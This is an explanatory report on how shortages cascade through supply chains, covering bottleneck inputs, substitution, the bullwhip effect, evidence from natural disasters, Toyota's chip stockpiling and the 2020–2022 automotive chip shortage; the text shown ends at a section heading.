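# Cascading failure in technology supply chains: workers, chips, batteries and AI infrastructure

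## How a shortage spreads through the layers of a supply chain

A supply chain is the set of firms that turn raw materials and work into a finished product. Its layers are called tiers. A tier-1 supplier sells to the final maker, a tier-2 supplier sells to tier 1, and so on back to the mines, gas wells and workers at the start of the chain. Upstream means towards that start, and downstream means towards the finished product and its user. In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) count up to ten tiers between Ford and its raw materials, with 1,400 companies at 4,400 sites in the first tier.

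A cascade is a loss of output in one firm or layer that causes further losses in firms that buy from it or sell to it. Colon and Hochrainer-Stigler (2022) point out in *Systemic risks in supply chains* that late deliveries are common and often harmless, because some firm along the chain has a safety stock, another supplier or a way to redesign the product. None of these helped in a case they describe from 2000, when lightning cut the power to a Philips factory in Albuquerque and a ten-minute fire followed. The fire damaged critical equipment, stopped two production lines for three weeks and reduced output for months. Ericsson, which then made mobile phones, could not find another supplier in time, and its losses were about fifty times the physical damage.

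### The scarcest essential input

Suppose a plant assembles 100 battery cabinets a day, and each cabinet needs one control chip and 20 battery modules. (The plant and its numbers are invented.) One day 2,000 modules arrive as usual but only 60 chips. The plant can finish 60 cabinets, and 800 modules stay on the shelf. As a rule:

output = the smallest, over all inputs, of (amount available ÷ amount needed per unit)

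For the cabinets this is the smaller of 60 ÷ 1 and 2,000 ÷ 20, which is 60. Economists call it the fixed-proportions rule, or the Leontief rule after Wassily Leontief. The chip layer is the bottleneck. Its capacity limits the output of the whole chain, so extra modules would not increase output.

The formula does not include price, so a part that costs almost nothing can stop a product worth thousands. Simchi-Levi and his co-authors found that some of Ford's largest exposures came from parts on which it spent relatively little. The trade publication SupplyChainBrain cites valves that cost a few dollars and o-rings that cost a few cents as examples from his work with Ford. Carmakers often have alternative suppliers and ample stocks for expensive components but neither for small ones.

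Taken literally, though, the rule implies that closing restaurants would stop steel production, because steel companies buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and for entertaining clients. To avoid this problem, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, asked industry analysts which inputs each of 55 industries could do without for two months. They then applied the rule only to essential inputs, those without which production stops however plentiful the others are. For steel, these were iron and energy.

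The distinction greatly affected their results. When a shortage of any input could limit production, their model of the British economy shrank by about half under the two most severe lockdown scenarios, some 30 percentage points more than the real economy did. Their May 2020 forecast, which let only shortages of essential inputs stop production, predicted a 21.5% fall in second-quarter GDP, close to the official estimate of 22.1%. However, the model did badly on vehicle manufacturing, and it assumes that imports never run short, so it cannot show what happens when a product depends on imported chips that become scarce.

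### When something else will do

Substitution means replacing a missing input, supplier or design with another. Economists measure how easy this is with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is zero when no replacement is possible. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, show how much depends on whether σ is exactly zero or merely very small. Their case is Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022. If gas makes up a share α of the economy's inputs, the other inputs stay constant and a fraction g of the gas remains, their production function reduces to:

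output relative to before = [α × g^(1 − 1/σ) + (1 − α)]^(1 / (1 − 1/σ))

With a gas share of 1%, a 20% cut in gas (g = 0.8) and σ = 0.05, the exponent 1 − 1/σ is −19, and 0.8 to the power −19 is about 69. The bracket is roughly 1.68, so output falls to 0.973 of its old level, a loss of 2.7%. If σ were exactly zero, the loss would be the full 20%, whatever the gas share. Once some substitution is possible, the loss depends on the share, and a share of 2% instead of 1% raises it from 2.7% to 4.4%.

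German industry cut its gas use by 26%. Output in energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly, and Moll and colleagues found no evidence of substantive cascading. They had a stake in that conclusion because they had forecast manageable costs in March 2022 against loud opposition, but the industrial figures fit it. Part of their explanation is that firms at any layer of the supply chain can find substitutes. A fertiliser plant that runs on gas may have no alternative to it, but the plant's customers can import ammonia. Firms can also substitute more when they have more time. Switching a glass furnace from gas to fuel oil takes months, but at least one German firm did it.

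The German result is good evidence about a commodity with many sellers and a few months' warning, but weaker evidence about an electronic part designed for one product. Gas from one country burns much like gas from another, whereas a control chip has its own connections and software, and another chip may not fit the board. Evidence on manufactured parts suggests that firms have much less room to substitute in the short run. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2019) examines American affiliates of Japanese firms after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, and reports that their output fell roughly one-for-one with their imports, which is close to the strict rule. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) traces the effects of thirty years of natural disasters on listed American firms. A disaster at a supplier significantly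 reduced its customers' sales growth only if the supplier made something specific, as judged by the type of good, its research spending or its patents.

### Downstream, upstream and sideways

In Pichler and colleagues' model, an industry's daily output is the smallest of what its workers can make, what its inputs allow and what its customers order. A shock can enter through any of these limits and then travel in three directions.

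A shortage spreads downstream when manufacturers cannot get the inputs they need. In March 2026, a fire at a supplier in Norway led the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to plan to stop producing two Range Rover models at its Solihull plant in England until 8 April, according to Supply Chain Digital's *Why JLR Plans to Temporarily Shut Down Solihull Plant*. Nothing was wrong at Solihull itself. JLR described the pause as short-term and limited in scope, according to Dhar's *Fresh trouble for JLR* (2026).

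A shortage travels upstream as lost orders. The same company, JLR, had provided a much larger example the year before, when a cyber attack halted its British factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025. Its suppliers could still make parts but faced cancelled or delayed orders, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a body that grades such incidents, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The centre estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected around 5,000 businesses, and The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* adds that JLR itself would bear over half the cost. British output of motor vehicles and trailers fell by 28.6% that September, though the restructuring of commercial vehicle plants accounted for some of this. The Office for National Statistics calculated that the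 drop took 0.17 percentage points off GDP in a month when GDP fell by 0.1%. Suppliers need cash or other customers to withstand this kind of shock, since stockpiled parts don't protect them from it.

A shortage also spreads sideways, between products that compete for the same capacity. The effect on each customer depends on allocation, the seller's decision about which customers receive scarce goods and how much. Under the simplest rule, which Pichler and his co-authors assume, the seller divides its output among customers in proportion to their orders. Suppose the cabinet plant's supplier can make 1,000 chips a day, of which the plant orders 100 and makers of other products order 900. If those other orders jump to about 1,567, the total is 1,667, and the plant receives 100 × 1,000 ÷ 1,667, or 60 chips. The plant is 40 chips short even though no machine has broken and no worker is missing.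 A rush to backup suppliers has the same effect. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that when one supplier fails several customers at once, those customers may all turn to the same alternatives and overload them.

Cascades often change direction. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when a disaster struck a specific supplier, the customer's other suppliers also lost sales, because the shock passed down to the customer as a missing part and back up to them as lost orders. The Norwegian fire raised the same worry for Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers. Maakindustrie's *Problems in supply chain halt Jaguar Land Rover production* quotes Johnathan Dudley of the accountancy firm Crowe, who thought suppliers had been able to absorb the blow of 2025 but feared the effect of another two weeks of halted production.

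### The same shock with a large stock and a small one

The plant described earlier makes 100 cabinets a day, with one control chip in each. Its chips come from a packaging firm, which cuts finished silicon wafers into chips, then connects, encloses and tests them. In this example, the packaging firm loses 40% of its staff for 50 days. If output is proportional to labour, as Pichler and his co-authors assume, and the firm divides its chips among customers in proportion to their orders, the plant receives 60 chips a day. It is short of 40 chips a day, or 2,000 over the 50 days.

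What happens next depends on the plant's days of cover, the number of days it can keep producing from its stock if deliveries stop. With 20 days of cover, it holds 2,000 chips. It draws 40 a day from this stock, which lasts exactly 50 days, so the plant loses no cabinets and its customers never learn of the shortage.

With 5 days of cover, the plant holds 500 chips. Deliveries have shrunk rather than stopped, so it draws only 40 chips a day from this stock, which lasts 500 ÷ 40 = 12.5 days. For the remaining 37.5 days the plant can build only 60 cabinets a day, and it builds 37.5 × 40 = 1,500 fewer than it normally would. Its customers then face a shortage too, which their own stocks may or may not cover.

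In general, cabinets lost = (daily shortfall × days) − stock, or zero if the stock is larger. This formula gives the following losses for shortages of different lengths.

| Days of cover | Chips in stock | 30-day shortage | 50-day shortage | 80-day shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 700 lost | 1,500 lost | 2,700 lost |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 lost | 1,000 lost | 2,200 lost |
| 20 | 2,000 | none | none | 1,200 lost |

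A plant with 20 days of stock appears unaffected by a shortage until the stock runs out. From then on, it loses 40 cabinets a day, the same as any other plant.

Substitution can also reduce the number of cabinets lost, but only after a delay. Suppose the 5-day plant finds a second source on the first day of the shortage and places an order. The lead time, from order to delivery, is 20 days, after which the source delivers 20 chips a day. The plant loses 300 cabinets between the day its stock runs out and day 20, then 20 a day for the remaining 30 days of the shortage, for a total of 900 instead of 1,500. With a lead time of 50 days, the second source would have saved nothing.

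Even the plant that lost no cabinets adds to the demand for chips, because its store is empty by day 50 and it has to replace 2,000 chips. Pichler and his co-authors assume that each day a firm orders what it needs for current demand plus one tenth of the gap in its stock. The plant would order 300 chips a day under that rule while using 100.

A manufacturer buys thousands of different parts and does not know which one will run short, so it is hard to choose which to stockpile, even if holding 1,500 extra chips may seem inexpensive. Simchi-Levi and his co-authors gave Ford a way to choose by comparing two numbers for each supplier site. Time to survive is the longest the whole system can run without loss after the site goes down, counting stocks and alternative sources. Time to recover is how long the site needs to return to full function. Losses begin when time to recover is longer than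 time to survive, which was under a week for many suppliers. Of the 4,534 sites examined, 2,773 would not have reduced Ford's vehicle sales at all if disrupted, and 408 would have had a very high impact.

Those figures probably make the chain look better than it is, because manufacturers know far less about the lower tiers than about their direct suppliers. Colon and Hochrainer-Stigler cite surveys by the Business Continuity Institute in which over half of disruptions seemed to start beyond direct suppliers.

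### Why workers are different from parts

The shock in the example began with people. The packaging firm cannot store its technicians' time the way the plant can store 20 days of chips. It can make up an hour lost on Monday only with overtime later, if it has the machines and staff. To prepare for a shortage of workers, the firm can either employ more people than it needs and pay them every day, or store the chips they package. A stock of parts is therefore also customers' main protection against a shortage of workers further up the chain.

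Labour is also hard to replace with other inputs in the short run. Even in the most flexible version of Pichler's model, where any material input can substitute for any other, extra material can't make up for missing workers. Firms also take longer to rebuild a workforce than to cut one. In the model, a firm can fill one thirtieth of a hiring gap each day but shed one fifteenth of a surplus, and Pichler and colleagues call even these rates rather rapid.

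If the missing 40% of the packaging firm's workers have quit for good, and the firm replaces them at the same hiring rate, the plant is short 40 chips on the first day, 38.7 on the second, and fewer each day after that. The total shortfall is 40 × 30 = 1,200 chips. A plant with 20 days of cover absorbs that easily, but one with 5 days loses 700 cabinets.

This calculation assumes that new technicians are fully productive immediately. If each needs 60 days of training before producing anything, the plant is short of 40 chips a day for 60 more days. That adds 2,400 missing chips, twice as many as the slow hiring caused, and brings the total to 3,600. The 20-day plant then loses 1,600 cabinets and the 5-day plant loses 3,100. A stock that exactly covered a 50-day absence is far too small when the workers have to be replaced.

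## Before 2020: amplified orders and the evidence from disasters

After its 50-day shortage, the cabinet plant described above uses 100 chips a day but orders 300 to refill its store. The packaging firm that receives these orders cannot tell how many of the chips will go into cabinets and how many into storage. Researchers have known since the 1950s that ordinary rules for managing stock can produce large swings in orders.

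Research on this subject began with a General Electric plant in Kentucky. Jay Forrester became a professor at MIT's new school of management in 1956, and General Electric's managers asked him why stocks at the plant kept rising and falling. *Fons et origo* (Lane, 2022) reports that Forrester simulated the problem on paper, using ideas about feedback from control engineering. He found that the company's own policies were enough to explain the swings. Production would have been unstable even if consumers had bought a constant amount, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*. Forrester published the case in 1958 and included it in his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*.

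The bullwhip effect is the growth of swings in orders as they pass from customers up to distant suppliers. The name came from the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (2004), in *Comments on "Information Distortion in a Supply Chain"*, recall hearing it from the company's executives in the early 1990s. Babies used nappies at a very steady rate, but orders for them varied widely from week to week.

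Forrester's colleagues turned the problem into a classroom exercise, the beer game. Four players each run one layer of a supply chain and see only their immediate customer's orders. In the classic version, retail demand rises once, from four cases per period to eight, yet orders swing more widely at each layer up the chain. John Sterman analysed the game in 1989 and attributed the swings to the players' mistakes. They tended to forget beer they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered more.

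Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) agree in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that players do this, but they prove that managers who make no mistakes would amplify orders too. Training can correct mistakes, but if sensible managers produce the same swings, firms have to change the contracts, prices and information managers work with. Both explanations are probably right, since players still amplified orders in later experiments that controlled for the causes Lee and his co-authors identified.

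### Four reasons to order more than you sell

Lee and his co-authors start with a retailer that does not amplify orders. It does not use past sales to forecast, its supplier delivers after a fixed lead time, placing an order costs nothing extra, and the price never changes. The retailer's best policy is to bring its stock back to the same level every period, so it orders what it sold in the period before. Removing any one of these four conditions makes orders vary more than sales.

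Demand forecasting has this effect when current sales help predict future sales. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a week, and half of any rise in one week carries over into the next. One week it sells 110. It orders 110 to replace them, plus extra because it now expects higher sales. If delivery takes three weeks, the shop allows for four weeks of higher sales under Lee and colleagues' formula (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.6 units), so it orders about 119 in total. Its order rises by 19, although customer demand rose by only 10. If sales then fall to 105, as the shop expected, its next order drops to about 100.

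Customers batch their orders because each order has a fixed cost and because shipping a full truckload is cheaper per unit. The effect on the supplier depends on when customers order. For example, a supplier might have 20 customers who each use an average of 10 chips a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 3, and who each order every five working days. The supplier receives orders for an average of 200 chips a day. If four customers order each day, the standard deviation of daily orders is about 13. It rises to about 90 if customers choose their days at random, and to 400 if they all order on the same day. Lee and colleagues report that the last pattern is common, because many assembly plants run their planning systems on the same monthly cycle. Some manufacturers get more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

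Price changes lead customers to buy ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer stocks up to 100 units when the price is low and then orders nothing for three periods. After that it keeps only 30 units in stock until the price drops again. The pattern of demand from its own customers does not change during this time.

Rationing is the most important cause in a shortage. Suppose a supplier can make 800 chips a day, ten customers need 100 each, and the supplier divides its output in proportion to orders. If all ten order what they need, each receives 80. If one orders 125 while the others order 100, it receives about 98 and the others get 78. All ten therefore have a reason to inflate their orders. If they all order 125, each still receives 80, but the supplier now sees orders for 1,250 chips a day when customers need only 1,000. In the model, buyers do not know in advance how much the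 supplier will produce, and the risk of being left with unwanted stock limits how much they inflate their orders.

One expensive example is Cisco, a network equipment maker that wrote off $2.1 billion of inventory in 2001. In 2000, after several years of shortages, it had committed to large orders of scarce components based on its salespeople's forecasts. As Lee and colleagues describe in their 2004 commentary, the salespeople had padded these forecasts, and customers had placed duplicate and even triplicate orders with Cisco's competitors. Cisco's contract manufacturers had inflated their orders in similar ways. Chip buyers placed duplicate orders again in 2021.

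Sellers can reduce buyers' incentive to exaggerate their orders by allocating scarce goods according to past sales instead of current orders, as General Motors did with its dealers. They can also write contracts that limit how much buyers can change their requests. In one common form, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, can change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then buy the resulting amount. Sharing information about production and stocks also helps, mainly by preventing panics over shortages that do not exist, but customers still compete for goods when a shortage is real.

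### Longer lead times, larger swings

Lee and his co-authors proved that longer lead times make orders more variable. In *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000), Chen, Drezner and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for a firm that forecasts demand by averaging it over the last p periods, one of the simplest methods. The firm orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to L times that average, where L is the lead time in periods.

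If customers buy one unit more than usual, the firm orders a unit to replace it. The extra unit also raises the average by 1/p and hence the stock target by L/p, so the order rises by 1 + L/p in total. When the unusual period drops out of the average p periods later, the target comes down again and the order falls by L/p. If demand in one period is independent of demand in any other, the variance of orders combines these two effects:

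variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With twelve periods of data and a lead time of eight, the ratio is at least 1 + 1.33 + 0.89, or 3.2. If the lead time doubles to 16, it is at least 7.2. The ratio compares variances, which are squared quantities, so the swings in orders are at least about 1.8 times as wide as those in demand in the first case and 2.7 times in the second.

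The two sides are equal if the firm's target depends only on average demand. Most firms also hold a safety stock, which they adjust when demand seems to become more or less variable, and these adjustments can add to the swings. However, *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues on the same research, reports simulations in which the bound was a good approximation for such firms too.

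The other assumptions are stronger. The supplier always delivers in full after a fixed lead time, and the firm can return unwanted stock for free. Independent demand also means that the firm is reacting to noise. Average demand never changes in this version of the model, so a firm that knew this would keep its target fixed, and its orders would vary exactly as much as its sales. Orders vary more than sales because the firm doesn't know whether a good month is the start of a trend.

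Amplification depends only on the ratio of L to p, so a firm whose lead time has doubled to 16 periods could bring it back to 3.2 by averaging over 24 periods instead of 12. That is sensible in a stable market, but during a crisis the firm would be forecasting largely from pre-crisis data.

Because the model fixes the lead time, it also leaves out a loop that can make a shortage worse. When orders exceed what a supplier can make, its customers wait longer. If they follow the rule above, the longer lead time raises their stock targets, so they order more and lengthen the wait again, even if none of them exaggerates its needs.

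The effect compounds with each layer. The ratios multiply if each firm forecasts from its customers' orders, but if every firm can see final demand, the formula applies with the lead times added together, and the effect compounds at a different rate. The table shows the ratio of the variance of orders to the variance of final demand when every layer has a lead time of eight periods and averages over twelve periods.

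| Orders placed by | Each firm sees only its customers' orders | Every firm sees final demand |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Second layer | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| Third layer | 33.5 | 13.0 |

Sharing sales data therefore removes much of the amplification, but even with complete information, the third layer's orders have 13 times the variance of final demand.

Real companies amplify far less than this on average. Bray and Mendelson examined 4,689 listed American companies between 1974 and 2008 and found that in about two-thirds of them, orders to suppliers varied more than sales to customers. The mean amplification was 15.8% of total demand variability, and the median was 6.7%. Company-wide quarterly figures probably hide larger swings in single products, because a surge in orders for one part can offset a fall in another. Even so, about a third of the companies did not amplify demand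 at all, so the formula is a better guide to what makes swings grow than to their size.

### Do small shocks average out?

The bullwhip effect can turn a modest disturbance into a large one within a single supply chain. Most macroeconomists long thought such disturbances hardly mattered to the economy as a whole. They relied on the diversification argument Robert Lucas made in 1977, that with enough firms and sectors, good years in some cancel out bad years in others.

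If an economy has n sectors of equal size and their shocks are independent, the variation in total output is proportional to 1/√n. If each sector's output typically varies by 10%, total output varies by 1% with 100 sectors and by 0.1% with 10,000. Under these assumptions, recessions need a cause that hits all sectors at once.

In November 2008, the head of Ford, Alan Mulally, made the opposite case when he asked the American Senate for emergency support for his company's rivals, General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies shared many suppliers and dealers, and he argued that the collapse of either competitor could disrupt Ford's production within days, if not hours. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues use his testimony to introduce a mathematical reply to Lucas in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012).

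Their simplest example is an economy in which one sector supplies all the others. Adding sectors doesn't make this economy safer, because a shock to the common supplier reaches all of them. But if every sector relies equally on every other, the shocks average out, as Lucas said. An economy's fragility therefore depends on how unequal its sectors are as suppliers, not on how many connections it has.

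To find out which example the United States resembles more, Acemoglu and his co-authors studied the links between several hundred American industries. They measured each industry's importance both as a direct supplier and as a supplier to other important suppliers. By both measures, a few industries mattered far more than the rest. The second measure followed a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. They calculated from its shape that volatility in the American economy falls more slowly than 1/n^0.15 as the economy is divided into a larger number of sectors, n.

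In the example with 10,000 sectors, an exponent of 0.5 (the square root rule) divides the 10% variation by 100, leaving 0.1%. An exponent of 0.15 divides it by only about 4, leaving about 2.5%. This is only a rough illustration, because the theorem describes how fast volatility falls, not its level. It also assumes that the pattern found among a few hundred industries would continue if statisticians divided the economy much more finely.

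In the model, shocks spread because of the network's shape alone, not because any input is essential. The elasticity of substitution between inputs is 1, compared with 0.05 in the calculation for German gas, so firms can replace a scarce input fairly easily and production does not stop suddenly. A chain in which a missing chip halts production should be more fragile, though the paper does not estimate by how much. Industry data also cannot show whether all the firms in an industry buy a part from the same factory. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that shocks to single sectors could plausibly move a whole economy, but testing whether shocks to single firms spread in practice required evidence about firms.

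### What earthquakes and hurricanes revealed

Such evidence is hard to get from ordinary business data. If a supplier and its customer both have a bad year, the supplier may have caused the customer's trouble, the customer may have caused the supplier's, or a recession may have hurt both. A natural disaster helps separate these explanations because it hits firms based on their location. If a distant customer's sales fall after a flood at its supplier, but similar firms' sales don't, the supply link is the likely reason.

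Barrot and Sauvagnat applied this method to 41 major American disasters. They identified links between firms from company accounts, in which listed firms have to name customers that bring in more than 10% of their sales. After a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. For each dollar of sales the supplier lost, its customers lost about $2.40, as one would expect if a missing part holds up a more valuable product. The customers' market value fell too, so investors did not expect them to make up all the lost sales later.

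The study's design gives convincing evidence of causation, but its data cover a narrow set of firms. They omit private and foreign suppliers, as well as links too small for a company to report, which may well include those for cheap parts whose shortages cause some of the worst stoppages. In a summary for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that their results plausibly extend to other shocks at single firms, such as strikes. That is reasonable, since a customer is left without parts whether a storm or a strike stops the supplier, but they did not test it.

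The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 let researchers follow a shock through a much more complete network. The credit-reporting company Tokyo Shoko Research records the suppliers and customers of most Japanese firms except the very smallest. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) used these records to compare firms outside the disaster area that had traded with firms inside it against those that had not.

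Firms with a supplier in the disaster area grew nearly four percentage points more slowly over the following year, and firms with a customer there grew about three points more slowly. The shock therefore spread to suppliers almost as strongly as to customers, and it also reached firms with only indirect links to the area. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and his co-authors estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, although the four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of the country's output.

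The comparison between firms is strong evidence that the shock spread along supply links. The figure for GDP depends more on the model's assumption about how easily firms can replace one input with another. Annual sales can also be the same for a firm that lost a little every month and one that stopped completely in April and made up most of the loss by December. The records show who trades with whom, but not what they trade or how much.

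Together with the almost one-for-one losses at American affiliates of Japanese firms after the same earthquake, these results suggest that a shortage can severely harm firms that depend on a particular part while reducing a large economy's growth by less than half a percentage point.

Inoue and Todo (2019) simulated the disaster day by day in *Firm-Level Propagation of Shocks Through Supply-Chain Networks*. Their model contains nearly a million Japanese firms and the actual links between them. Each firm holds some stock and needs inputs in fixed proportions. If a supplier fails, the firm can turn to its other suppliers in the same industry, but it cannot find new ones. They fitted the model to Japanese production after the earthquake and found that the indirect losses were much larger than the direct ones.

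They then used it to predict the effects of a possible earthquake in the Nankai Trough, which would hit some of Japan's main industrial cities. Direct damage would reduce production by 0.5% of GDP, and the spread of shortages would reduce it by another 10.6%. They also reran the simulation with different networks. Losses were larger when a few firms had very many links, when firms could not replace inputs, and when supply chains formed loops, so that a firm depended indirectly on its own customers.

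The simulation's result depends heavily on its assumptions. Simulated firms that can never find a new supplier will lose more than real firms, which had some success finding new ones after 2011. The 10.6% is therefore better read as an estimate of the loss if firms adapt very little. It is also not directly comparable with the 0.47 points for 2011, because the simulated earthquake strikes a much more industrial region.

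Inoue and Todo's *Disruption Risk Evaluation on a Large-scale Production Network with Establishments and Products* (2024) points out two other weaknesses in models of this type. Data on firms usually give only the address of the headquarters, so a simulated earthquake may destroy an office and spare the factory, or the reverse. Industry codes are also too coarse to show whether one supplier's product can replace another's. When Inoue and Todo rebuilt the network of Japanese manufacturers from individual sites, shocks spread further than in the network of firms. In the firm network, shocks that began in Tokyo, where many companies have their headquarters, did more harm than those that began elsewhere, but this difference disappeared in the site network. However, the links between sites are estimates, because no data set records them.

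### What Toyota changed after 2011

The earthquake showed carmakers how little they knew about their suppliers' suppliers. It damaged a factory at Naka, north-east of Tokyo, where the chipmaker Renesas produced a large share of the world's microcontrollers for cars, the small chips that control functions such as engines and brakes. The factory took about three months to restart. The disaster also closed the only plant that made Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint glitter. Ford told its dealers to stop ordering some vehicles in a shade of black. Merck, which made the pigment, later set up a second production line in Germany.

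Toyota needed about six months to bring production outside Japan back to normal. According to Reuters (2021), in *How Toyota thrived when the chips were down*, the company worked out that the disaster could affect supplies of more than 1,200 parts and materials, and listed 500 items, including Renesas chips, that would need a more secure supply. It also built a database of lower-tier suppliers to identify sooner which parts a disaster put at risk.

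Toyota chose to hold stocks of chips, requiring its suppliers to keep two to six months' worth, depending on how long each chip took to arrive after an order. Much of this stock sat with parts makers such as Denso and with the chipmakers. In return, Reuters reports, Toyota gave suppliers back part of the price cuts it demanded each year.

This was a large change for the company best known for just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them, but it applied only to some parts. Chips are small and cheap to store, so several months' supply costs far less than the same supply of seats or engines would. Chips also have long lead times, and tying the stock to the lead time helps a firm keep producing until a second source delivers.

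A four-month stock would give the cabinet plant about 120 days of cover, or 12,000 chips. The plant could survive a complete stop in deliveries for 120 days, or a 40% cut for 300 days. A large stock can also limit the bullwhip effect if its owner draws it down during a shortage and waits to refill it. Toyota had the advantage of starting early, but if every buyer tried to build such a stock while chips were already scarce, the extra orders would make the shortage worse.

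The policy protected only the parts it covered. In April 2016, earthquakes in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, damaged a factory where Toyota's supplier Aisin made door parts. Toyota had to stop most of its assembly lines in Japan for about a week. Aisin moved some of the work to other plants, and Toyota restarted the lines in stages before the end of the month.

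## 2020–2022: how the chip shortage began, spread and stopped car plants

Toyota's chip stocks faced a much harder test in 2021, when a worldwide shortage stopped assembly lines at nearly every large carmaker. The shortage began with a fall in demand as Covid-19 spread in spring 2020. Carmakers closed plants and cancelled orders for parts, including chips. World car sales fell by more than a third at their lowest point, in March and April, according to *Simulating and Evaluating Supply Chain Disruptions Along an End-to-End Semiconductor Automotive Supply* (Jaenichen, Liepold and colleagues, 2021).

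Meanwhile, people working at home bought laptops, tablets, games consoles and wireless routers. The change showed in the revenue of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which runs the world's largest foundries, factories that make chips designed by other companies. According to TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), its revenue from car chips fell 23% between the second and third quarters of 2020, to 2% of the total. Revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes chips for computers and servers, rose 25%, to 37% of the total.

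Car buyers then came back sooner than carmakers had expected. On the *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that automotive customers had still been reducing their demand in the third quarter and that demand had recovered suddenly in the fourth. Other customers had kept many of TSMC's production lines busy all year. TSMC's car-chip revenue rose by 27% in the fourth quarter, but only to roughly its level in the second quarter, when much of the car industry was in lockdown.

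TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that the company first heard of a shortage in December 2020 and began making as many car chips as it could in January 2021. In spring 2021, he expected to catch up with customers' minimum requirements by the end of June. Liu said the shortage would not be over then, because car chips take seven to eight months to pass through the supply chain (Blanchard, 2021).

General Motors, Ford and Stellantis had already closed plants or cut production of some models in the first quarter of 2021. The forecasting firm IHS Markit expected the shortage to reduce production by 672,000 vehicles that quarter, according to Chang (2021), who works for a catastrophe-modelling company.

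### Why chipmakers could not catch up

A chip can take six months or more to make, from bare wafer to finished product, according to Jaenichen et al. A carmaker that cancelled an order in April 2020 and placed it again in October might therefore have waited until April 2021, even if the factory had started work at once. Factories usually could not start at once, because they already run day and night and expanding capacity can take up to a year.

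Building a new factory takes much longer. Construction takes about two years and costs $4 billion to $20 billion, according to *Understanding Systemic Disruption from the Covid-19-induced Semiconductor Shortage for the Auto Industry* (Ramani, Ghosh and Sodhi, 2022). The owner then needs another two or three years of experience before enough of the chips on each wafer work.

Few chipmakers wanted to build such factories for car chips. Most chips in a car are mature-node chips, which are made with older, cheaper manufacturing technology and earn lower margins than the advanced chips in phones and computers. An old factory whose machines are paid off can make them profitably, but a new one has to recover its cost from chips that sell for very little. TSMC planned to invest $25 billion to $28 billion in 2021, about 80% of it in its most advanced processes and only about 10% in what it calls specialty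 technologies, which are used to make many car chips.

The boom in laptops and phones affected old production lines as well as new ones. The devices' processors come from new lines, but they also need cheap chips from old lines to manage power, radio signals and cameras. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, lists the manufacturing processes in shortest supply, which are named after a length in nanometres. Scarce microcontrollers came from processes between 40 and 250 nanometres, and scarce analogue chips, the type used for power and radio, came from processes between 40 and 800. TSMC counts only processes of 16 nanometres and below as advanced. Carmakers were therefore competing with electronics companies for some of the same older machines.

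Carmakers could not easily switch to chips meant for phones. A car chip has to survive years of heat, cold and vibration, and changing the chip or the factory that makes it usually requires months of new tests. Phil Amsrud, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, cited these stricter qualification requirements as one reason weaker demand for phones did not quickly free up chips for cars.

Amsrud also said that the wait for a chip grew from three or four months before the pandemic to a year or longer in 2021 and 2022. As a rough guide, the formula by Chen and colleagues implies that if a firm averages demand over twelve months, its orders vary more than its sales, with at least 1.9 times the variance when delivery takes four months and at least 5 times when it takes twelve.

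### From a wafer to an unfinished car

In an example from Jaenichen and colleagues, a chipmaker makes a radar sensor's chip from a silicon wafer and sells it to a tier-2 supplier, which builds the sensor. A tier-1 supplier combines the sensor with other components in a driver-assistance system, and the carmaker installs the system in the car. There may be more steps. Chipmakers such as NXP and Infineon have TSMC make some of their chips, and NXP ships wafers from its own factories in Texas to other sites for testing and assembly.

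When the carmaker cancels an order for driver-assistance systems, each firm in this chain cuts its own orders, and the foundry eventually gives the freed capacity to another customer. The carmaker may not know this, because it has no contract with the foundry. Ramani and his co-authors report that General Motors bought parts from about 250 suppliers, which bought their chips from 11 chipmakers.

Months later, the car reaches the end of the assembly line with its engine, seats and wheels but without the driver-assistance system. All the chips in an average car were worth about $500 in 2020, according to S&P Global Mobility, so the missing chip probably cost a few dollars at most. The carmaker can stop the line, as Ford did at its Kansas City plant, or leave out the feature, as Tesla did with a redundant backup unit in some countries. It can also build the car and add the missing components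 later, as General Motors did with some vehicles. This kept GM's workers busy, but the company had paid for every other part of vehicles it could not yet sell.

Many carmakers also put scarce chips in their most profitable vehicles, which protected their earnings better than their output.

### A freeze and a fire

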